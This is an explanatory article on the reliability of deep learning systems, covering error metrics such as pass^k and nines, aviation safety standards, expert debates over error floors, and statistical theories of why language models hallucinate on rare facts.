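# Is reliability a hard barrier for deep learning? Error rates, brittleness and expert assessments

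## What does reliability mean for a deep learning system?

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it on data instead of writing out the rules by hand. It is used in chatbots, image and speech recognition, and driverless taxis. The reliability of such a system is the probability that it does what its users require, every time, under stated conditions of use. Deep learning systems can do many things that nobody knows how to program directly, but they sometimes fail at tasks they usually get right. Some researchers regard these failures as the main obstacle to relying on the technology. Others expect error rates to keep falling, or expect engineers to build dependable systems around fallible models. The two groups often use the word "reliable" for different things, so this section starts by defining the terms.

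### Training, testing and averages

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces numbers that represent an answer. What it computes depends on its parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random parameters. A program runs the network on some examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce that error, and moves it a little. It repeats this with more examples thousands or millions of times. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the right answer is the next word. Developers usually then train the model further on human ratings or on problems with checkable answers.

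Nobody writes down the rules a network learns, so engineers can't check them for mistakes as they would a program. Instead, developers run the trained network on data they held back from training and measure the share it gets right. This average accuracy makes sense as the field's standard score because training reduces average error, and fresh examples show whether the network learned something general or merely memorised what it saw.

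The score carries over only to inputs like those in the data. A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of the inputs it learned from. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs it meets in use differ from these, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a car that learned to drive in sunshine meets snow. For this reason, NIST, the US standards institute, advises developers in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) to pair accuracy figures with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

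Even with no shift, an average score weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. A network can therefore score well while failing on most of the long tail, the engineers' term for the many kinds of input that are each very rare but together common. Conventional software shows a similar pattern. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), Xingyu Zhao, who works on software reliability, recalls Adams's classic study of nine large IBM products in the 1980s. About a third of the observed faults each caused trouble only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Ten thousand such faults would together produce two failures a year, but removing a hundred of them would prevent only 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A count of known faults therefore gives little idea of how often a system will fail.

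### Capability, and four things people mean by reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. The AI developer Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that the same test can measure either capability or reliability. Engineers first use a new test to find out whether the system can do the task at all, and a low score is welcome because it leaves room to improve. Once the system passes nearly every time, they keep running the test to check that it still does.

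In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability, and identified four components. They then measured these components in AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome. Language models fall short of this because they normally choose each word by a weighted random draw. Even with that randomness turned down to zero, small differences in how busy servers group and round their arithmetic can change an answer. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that, given the same customer and policy, approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two.

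Robustness means performance holds when the wording, the data format or the tools change. An agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" is not robust.

Predictability is how well a system's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Part of this is calibration, or how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a team lets a code-reviewing agent block changes automatically whenever its confidence passes 85%, then finds that its 90% warnings are correct only 55% of the time and that it has blocked dozens of sound changes. Calibration alone is not enough. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which cases to check.

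Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as limiting the harm when something goes wrong. Two file-management agents may both succeed on 80% of tasks, but when they fail, one puts folders in the wrong place and the other permanently deletes documents. The researchers leave this component of reliability out of their overall score because averaging would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. Zhao separates safety from reliability altogether, arguing that frequent harmless errors make a system unreliable but not dangerous.

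A system that is always right is also consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time, so enough capability might seem to make these distinctions pointless. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but only for perfect accuracy. Below 100%, two systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both average 80% on the same ten tasks in different ways. Agent A always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any of the ten on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts.

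Two measures separate them. Pass@k, widely used for code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, which tests agents on requests from simulated retail and airline customers. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

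For agent A, p is 1 on eight tasks and 0 on two, so repeating a task never changes the result. For agent B, the probability of five successes in a row is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and the probability of five failures in a row is 0.2^5, or 0.00032.

| | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |

Each task's success rate has to be raised to the fifth power before averaging across tasks. Raising A's overall average to the fifth power would also give 0.33, which is wrong because A's failures all fall on the same two tasks. Anthropic's example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which has about a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row, holds for an agent like B that has the same rate on every task.

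Real agents fall between the two. In the original τ-bench experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. So it solved some tasks almost every time, as A does, and was erratic on many others.

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from a handful of runs by calculating the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds on four runs out of five, there are ten ways to pick three runs, and four of them avoid the failed run, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40. Cubing the success rate instead gives 0.8^3, or 0.51. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which set out the standard method for pass@k, showed that the equivalent shortcut there gives estimates that are consistently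 too low. By the same mathematics, the shortcut for pass^k gives estimates that are too high on average.

Which agent is better depends on whether the user has a verifier, meaning any check, by machine or person, that tells a correct output from a wrong one. A programmer with good automatic tests can run B five times and keep an answer that passes, which raises the success rate from 80% to nearly 100%. Running A five times gains nothing. A customer-service desk has no such check, so it notices a wrong refund only after the refund has gone out. A is the better choice there because its owner can find the two tasks it fails and hand them to a person. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on what an agent can achieve with repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on its consistent performance. It also points out that pass^k is still an aggregate.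 An update that fixes three tasks and breaks three others can leave the score unchanged.

### Nines, and how many a use requires

Engineers often express success rates in nines. A rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each further nine cuts failures tenfold, so a million requests produce 100,000 failures at one nine and 1,000 at three. Uptime for computer services is often measured the same way. A site that is up 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and one that is up 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes. Kevin Kelly argues on his blog The Technium that a team cannot get from the third nine to the fourth by doing more of what it already does, and that it needs new redundancy, new monitoring and often a new organisation.

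Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that every nine of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on) takes the same amount of work, and that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only reached the first. He loosely recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

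How many nines a system needs depends on how much harm a failure can do and whether a person can catch it first. When someone reads and corrects everything a drafting aid or coding assistant produces, a bad suggestion takes up some of that person's time. Rabanser and colleagues credit this arrangement for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their errors. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. Requirements can also differ within the same kind of work. Karpathy distinguishes casual programming, where a mistake hardly matters, from production software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

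Aviation has the strictest numerical reliability standards in common use. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, ranks system failures by severity and sets a maximum probability per flight hour for each rank: about one in 1,000 for minor failures, such as those that slightly increase the crew's work, one in 100,000 for major ones, one in ten million for hazardous ones, and one in a billion for catastrophic ones, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

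That last figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, though people often quote it, as Rabanser and colleagues do, as an overall target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the 1960s the British regulators of Concorde started from a rate of roughly one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. This gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such failures together. To make the analysis manageable, they later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion. The FAA says the numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

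The regulator also does not accept a calculation on its own. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so designers reach one in a billion by building systems in which several things must go wrong together to cause one. For complex software, where nobody can test every state, manufacturers may rely on strict control of how they specify, write and check the code. These differences make it hard to compare a model's benchmark score with an aviation standard. The model's 99.9% is the share of correct answers on a test, while the regulator's figure is the probability per hour of one particular kind of disaster. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day with 99.9% reliability fails about once a day.

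### Reliability for whom?

In software engineering, reliability has long meant failure-free operation for a stated period under stated conditions. It therefore depends on the users and the conditions of use as well as the system. Two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates if one often types the input that triggers a fault and the other almost never does.

Zhao applies this to language models. The central idea is the operational profile, a list of the demands that a group of users makes, with the probability of each. The chance of failure on the next demand is the sum of the probabilities of all the demands on which the system fails. If a model fails on a demand only some of the time, that demand's probability is multiplied by its failure rate. The same model can therefore have a different chance of failure under a different profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise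 Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds a formal method on this definition. In one of its experiments, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A hypothetical user whose questions resembled the first set nine times out of ten would get about 87% right answers, and one with the opposite mix would get about 59%, so no single figure for GPT-4o could be correct for both.

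Users also differ in what they count as a failure. A refusal to answer may annoy one user but be what another requires. The service also changes when its provider updates the model, the hidden instructions or the documents it consults, so last year's evidence may no longer apply. Zhao holds that a proper reliability claim has to specify all of this. In his example, a company would accept a particular version of its customer-support model, for one conversation about a billing dispute with a specified population of customers, only if the evidence showed with 95% confidence that the chance of a serious failure was below 2.5%. How much testing it takes to show a low failure rate is a separate problem, most visible in driverless cars.

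Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition carries over to AI agents yet. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it can be unclear whether it failed. It may encounter any web page or instruction, so nobody can list the demands on it in advance, and its tools and surroundings keep changing. Rabanser's team therefore scores the components of reliability separately and does not claim to estimate the probability of failure-free operation. Zhao would keep the definition and accept harder modelling, though he concedes that nobody has validated his whole scheme and that agents need more work. His approach looks workable now for a narrow service with good records of what its customers ask. A general-purpose agent has no obvious source for an operational profile, so separate scores are more practical there.

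## Why do some researchers see reliability as the central obstacle?

Conventional software has faults too, yet banks and airlines depend on it. The case that unreliability is a special obstacle for deep learning rests on three premises:

- The most valuable uses need very low error rates.
- Deep learning's errors on rare and novel inputs fall too slowly to meet that need.
- Nothing outside the model, such as checking software or human review, makes up the difference.

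If all of these premises are true, deep learning won't be used for its most valuable applications, no matter how high its average scores get. Not all researchers who make this argument accept every premise, and they disagree about how permanent the obstacle is.

### What would count against each premise

In *New Paper*, their blog post about the study of AI agents described above, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working on their own in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of reliability. Agents' speed makes this requirement harder to meet. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years. A coding agent that made one mistake in seven years' worth of a person's output would still err much more often than once every seven years, because it writes code constantly.

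Plenty of useful work requires less reliability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of deep learning's best-known critics, gives the example of photo tagging. His phone occasionally confuses baby pictures of his two children, but he doesn't plan to get rid of it. Widespread use of AI isn't enough to refute the premise, though, because in much of that use a person makes the output more reliable by checking it. Stronger evidence would be businesses that let agents with one or two nines of reliability do important work unsupervised, and still profited from it after paying for the mistakes.

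The claim that errors fall too slowly is about rare and novel inputs, so a better average score doesn't refute it. Suppose unusual requests make up 1% of the total and a model fails on half of them. Even if it handled every other request correctly, its overall success rate would be 99.5%, short of 99.9%. A better test would measure how often successive models fail on the same kinds of unusual input, with the test cases kept out of the training data. If that failure rate fell tenfold every year or so, the claim would be hard to defend.

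An outside check could catch most of a model's errors. If a model is right 90% of the time and a verifier catches 99% of its wrong answers and sends them to a person, only one answer in a thousand will be wrong and uncaught, and the person will handle about a tenth of the cases. The premise that the model gets no outside help therefore fails wherever someone can build such a verifier at a reasonable price. In his 2018 critique of deep learning, Marcus cites a reason for doubt from the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, who argues that aircraft designers build complex systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, while machine learning offers no comparable guarantees for its parts.

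### Three readings of "hard barrier"

A hard barrier could be a limit in principle, meaning a minimum error rate that training cannot reduce. For example, successive rounds of training might cut a system's failure rate from 10% to 3%, then to 1.2%, then to 1.02%, approaching 1% but never falling below it. That system could not exceed 99% reliability, however much was spent on training.

The barrier could instead be cost. In that case the error rate could always be reduced further, but each additional nine of reliability would cost more than the last, until nobody would pay for the next one. If each nine cost ten times as much as the one before, a company that spent $1 million on the first would have to spend $1 billion on the fourth.

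The need for reliability could instead just delay deep learning, with systems becoming reliable enough years after they are first demonstrated. If each additional nine of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, for example) took two years, a system that works 90% of the time today would reach 99.999% in eight years.

These readings are easy to confuse because a system stuck at 99% looks the same under all of them, but their consequences are very different. An error floor means researchers need another method, a cost limit means only some uses are worth pursuing, and a delay means today's failures are weak evidence about the next decade.

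### Arguments for an error floor

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the most explicit argument for a limit in principle. It concerns language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, building on what they have already written. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed this formula at a New York University seminar in September 2025 and added, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." In an earlier post, reproduced on the Japanese notebook page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), he accepted that training can make e smaller but not that it can remove the problem.

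The formula alone doesn't show that error rates have a floor. A 1,000-token answer is right about 37% of the time when e is one in 1,000, and 99% of the time when e is one in 100,000. For any fixed length, a small enough e brings the chance of a correct answer as close to 100% as anyone wants. LeCun's conclusion therefore also requires either that e has a floor or that the length of useful answers keeps growing faster than e falls.

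The error-compounding argument also holds only if errors are permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether independent, unrecoverable errors fairly describe systems guided by a verifier. A model that detects a wrong step and backtracks does not fit the formula. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

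LeCun's argument, if correct, applies to models that produce answers token by token, not to deep learning as a whole. His proposed replacement, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is still a neural network that learns from data, but it predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel.

Marcus's objection applies to deep learning more widely. His *Deep Learning* (2018) lists ten concerns about the method, including that its answers "often cannot be fully trusted" and that engineers find it hard to build robust systems with it. He traced many of them to one weakness, which he illustrated with a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network would answer 14.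 Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had never required the last output to be 1. Adding more units or layers did not help.

Marcus argued that the much larger networks of 2018 had the same trouble with inputs outside the range of their training, and that deep learning had "as yet" no general solution. This is a limit in principle, though "as yet" leaves room for a solution. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several, so the limit he described applies to deep learning used alone.

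In a later essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued that how much that weakness matters depends on the stakes. He thought deep learning was at its best where rough results would do and not good enough where "a single error can cost a life". One of his examples was a Tesla that encountered a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. It recognised neither the person, who was partly hidden behind the sign, nor the sign, which was out of its usual place, and the human driver had to take over. Marcus also doubted that larger models would help. Researchers had shown that language models get steadily better at predicting words as they grow, but he objected that this is not the same as understanding them. He cited work from Google in which bigger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy.

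Some of the evidence in that essay is out of date. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, continued a story about someone drinking cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice with the drinker's death. Current models don't make that mistake. Marcus can reply that fixing known errors leaves the unknown ones. That is true, but he could say the same however good the models became, so only failure rates on new cases can settle the question. He noted in Fortune (2025) that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and was still unreliable. Without a comparison of failure rates, this doesn't show whether errors became rarer.

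In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus praised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because leaked source code showed a language model working inside a large body of hand-written rules, including one conditional with 486 branch points. He took this as proof that Anthropic could not trust the model alone. He may be right, but most large applications contain many hand-written rules, and their presence doesn't show how much they contribute to the agent's success.

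An experiment he described a day later is better evidence because it compared systems with and without such rules. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reported a Tufts University study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack is moved one piece at a time. A hybrid of neural networks and a conventional planning program solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural robot controller. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural controllers never did. Marcus thinks help from outside the model is necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that Claude Code "still can't be trusted", and the hybrid's 78% supports his caution, since it falls short of even one nine of reliability (90%).

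### Is the next nine worth the price?

By November 2026, Marcus was putting more weight on money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) acknowledged the argument that reliability is improving but replied that it "may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". This objection is about cost, and it could hold even if reliability improves steadily and there is no error floor.

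Marcus's argument also differs from the claim that each extra nine of reliability costs more than the last, and he doesn't estimate what a nine costs. His evidence is that AI companies struggle to make a profit and that studies have found poor returns for businesses that buy their products. Unreliable output could explain the poor returns, but so could high prices or a delay in reorganising work around the tools. Rabanser and colleagues think reliability is holding agents back, but they also list human and organisational factors as separate causes of slow economic impact.

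### The nines arrive late

Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines" is the best-known version of the view that reliability is a source of delay. His rule is that every nine takes the same amount of work, so the effort does not rise with each nine, and the rule includes no floor on error rates. He recalls getting through two or three nines in five years at Tesla, or roughly two years per nine. At that pace, a product that demonstrates 90% success needs another seven to ten years to reach five nines (99.999%).

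Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade before companies could treat agents like employees or interns. He called the remaining problems "tractable" and said his estimate was an intuition based on some 15 years in the field. He thought the gap between demonstration and product was widest where failures have serious consequences, and that a product behaves badly in many separate situations that engineers must fix. He also said that agents do poorly on material unlike what is on the internet. Marcus makes a similar complaint, but Karpathy drew a far more hopeful conclusion from it.

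Even if each nine takes equal work, as Karpathy's rule holds, it need not take equal time. A larger team, more computing power or AI that helps with the patching could shorten the wait for each nine, so the rule is compatible with both fast and slow progress. Karpathy's own experience soon changed. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him in 2026 as saying of the models he used over the December break, "I can't remember the last time I corrected it." He was describing casual programming, where he had come to trust the system, and a user who has stopped correcting a model may also have stopped checking its work. For professional software he kept the old standard, telling programmers in another passage Dubach quotes, "You're still responsible for your software just as before."

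The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view from the history of engineering. In an earlier essay, *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they noted that almost every product runs into an endless variety of unplanned cases in the real world, and that getting from a successful prototype to the mass market often takes five or ten years. They suspected that machine-learning researchers had underestimated this because the field's early commercial successes were in advertising and product recommendation, where a failure does little harm.

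In work with Rabanser, they measured reliability and found it improving much more slowly than accuracy. Like Karpathy, Rabanser and colleagues expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They therefore reject a straight-line projection of the measured trend, which would have agents reaching 100% reliability in about three years. On their assumption, reliability keeps improving but never reaches 100%. They expect unreliability to keep delaying agents unless developers work on reliability as a goal separate from accuracy. They do not think agents based on language models are on track for the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability that would solve the problem.

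### Will capability bring reliability with it?

Optimists about deep learning expect reliability to follow capability after a lag, without separate work to achieve it. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to found the field, said in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". In 2016 he had urged hospitals to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote in Nautilus in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton's timing was wrong, but his error is consistent with a delay and does not show that deep learning will never reach very high reliability.

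Patel gave Karpathy a more specific argument for a short lag. Self-driving engineers spent much of their time building basic perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes. Today's large models already have much of this, so moving them into a new kind of work might be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was unsure how much of this ability the models have without further work. He replied that language models still make mistakes and do not generalise automatically.

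Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this possibility among the ways they could be wrong. They write that if an agent is right 99% of the time, users might tolerate the remaining 1% even when it is unpredictable. They disagree for high-stakes work, but they consider it an open question whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning and giving models more time to compute, could improve all aspects of reliability, or whether each would need painstaking work of its own. They and the optimists both expect errors to fall, and differ mainly on this question.

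### Is something else the real bottleneck?

Another objection is that agents would fall short even if they never failed at tasks they can already do. When Patel asked what was holding agents back, Karpathy answered that they don't have enough intelligence and that they lack continual learning, the ability to learn on the job and retain it. They can pass doctoral-level quizzes, he said, but "still cognitively feel like a kindergarten or an elementary school student". On this account, agents lack judgement as well as consistency. Karpathy, who described the march of nines, therefore does not think reliability is the whole problem.

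LeCun and Marcus also want more than lower error rates. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun argued that language models cannot truly plan. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thought. In a 2026 interview that Antithesis summarised in *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said that such AI would need better models of the world and better reasoning about time and space, and that these would take at least a decade. Rabanser and his co-authors treat reliability as one of six barriers to general AI that the UK's AI Security Institute has identified.

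Repeated attempts help separate these explanations. An agent that never completes a task in a hundred tries lacks a capability, perhaps planning, while one that succeeds in seventy of them lacks reliability. A lack of continual learning is harder to identify because it can look like either problem. A new employee who sends an invoice to the wrong department usually learns from the correction. An agent that retains nothing can make the same mistake every week, and its employer will call it unreliable even though the underlying problem is that it can't learn.

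## Why do trained networks fail on rare and unfamiliar inputs?

Marcus's small networks copied 15 as 14 because every binary number in their training data ended in 0. Large networks learn from far more varied data, but they too can learn a rule that fits all of that data and fails on something new. Researchers have described several ways this happens, and more training data would help a great deal with some of them and hardly at all with others.

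### How little a rare case counts

Rare inputs have little effect on what a network learns because they barely affect its average error. Suppose one image in 100,000 from a car's cameras shows a loose horse on a motorway. A network that gets every one of these images wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. If a change to its parameters corrected those errors but caused new ones on one ordinary image in 50,000, the average error would rise, and training would push the parameters back.

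The horse may also be missing from the training data altogether. If a kind of input has frequency f, a set of N independently chosen examples contains it fN times on average. The chance that the set contains none is (1 − f)^N, which for small f is very close to e^(−fN). For a one-in-100,000 case, the numbers are:

| Training examples (N) | Expected appearances (fN) | Chance of no appearance |
|---|---|---|
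| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

One such case hardly matters, but the long tail has many. Suppose 10,000 situations each occur once in 100,000 inputs, so that together they make up 10% of all inputs. A training set of 100,000 examples will miss about 3,700 of them, and 3.7% of the inputs in use will come from situations absent from the training data. A million examples would cover nearly all 10,000 situations, but a real tail also includes situations that occur once in a million inputs, or once in ten million. If each of these rarer tiers makes up 1% of inputs, every tenfold increase in data covers roughly one more tier and lowers the share of inputs from unseen situations by about one percentage point.

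A case that appears only once or twice is hard to learn from. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) identifies the shortage of data on rare and atypical cases as the main obstacle to accuracy, rather than mislabelled examples. By Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example if it labels the example correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't if trained without it. Feldman proved that on long-tailed data a learner has to memorise to get close to the lowest achievable error. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and text support the theory, though it is unclear how far the result extends to more typical datasets.

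Large networks have enough capacity to memorise even arbitrary labels. Current models therefore struggle with rare cases more because one example gives little guidance about similar cases than because training ignores it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples still help a model handle new combinations of rare features. The arithmetic above holds for any system that learns from examples, whatever its size. A bigger training set changes how rare a case has to be before it is absent from the data.

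### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often things missing from a training set will turn up, without knowing what they are. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next example will be new is the share of examples so far that occurred exactly once. If the examples are in random order, the last one was new when it arrived only if no other example matches it, so the chance that it was new equals the share that occurred exactly once. In the illustration above, about 3,700 of the 100,000 examples (3.7%) would be the only one of their kind, which matches the share of unseen inputs.

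In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The argument concerns base models, which are language models trained only to predict text.

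Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only guess one that was not in its training data. A few people's birthdays appear many times in the data, while many others appear once, perhaps in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, then by the Good–Turing estimate about 20% of further birthday facts drawn from the same source would be about people absent from the training data. A base model imitates its source, so it produces birthdays for such people about as often as the source does, and it gets them wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how much is missing from the training data, and need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

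The exact bound has some correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s at 20%, E at 364, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the floor is about 18%. With only a million examples it is about 8%, because the third term is then much larger. The team also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so the floor could not be much higher.

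A more general result lies behind this. Suppose a language model is used to sort statements, half of them true and half random errors, by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues showed that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task, minus small corrections. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore causes hallucinations, not just missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The question required no obscure fact, but the model received the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

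The once-seen explanation accounts less well for invented references to books and articles. Models have often produced them, even though most publications appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), an updated version of the paper, suggests that networks store titles less reliably than a database would.

### What the hallucination bound assumes

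Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contains no falsehoods, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Dropping any of these assumptions should raise the error rate. Their assumptions that the model is calibrated and that the facts have no pattern are more open to challenge.

Calibration here means, roughly, that the model gives likely-looking statements the same total probability as they have in the data. Training on text encourages this, because a model that gave them too much or too little could lower its error by rescaling its probabilities. Further training can undo this calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".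 For example, a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that poor calibration alone does not keep a model from hallucinating. If a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, it will hallucinate with high probability, and more data alone cannot prevent this. They assume, as Kalai and Vempala did, that true statements are very scarce and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

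That last assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for many other facts. For example, someone who has never seen the sum 4,817 + 2,306 can still work it out. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original assumptions rule out discovery, because they leave a model almost no chance of stating a truth it has not read. The team trained language models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and tested them on answers published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries. In subjects with structure, some guesses that the theory counts as hallucinations turn out to be right.

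Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original theory. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based only on the one before, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then trained four small transformers (the type of network behind current chatbots) on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination in one of them by about 40%, because it made the model overconfident about facts it had right. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition cut hallucination by only 8 to 10%, and only at the start of training. The direction of the effect supports the theory, but these models are far smaller than any in commercial use.

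A separate argument from the theory of computation is that any model must be wrong on some of the infinitely many possible inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but argues that users care about the probability of an error, which good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make arbitrarily small. Its proof shows that inevitable errors on some inputs do not imply a minimum error rate above zero, but it does not show that anyone could collect the data needed.

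### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could use the later stages of training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten prominent benchmarks the team reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave a little.

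On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The team proposes penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only when p is above 75%. They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, along with a simple fix for hallucination in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the fix cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of questions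 to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer optimising for accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the fix improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the fix, all four still scored below zero at the higher penalties, which is worse than never answering. This suggests that stating the penalty is not enough to make a model suitably cautious.

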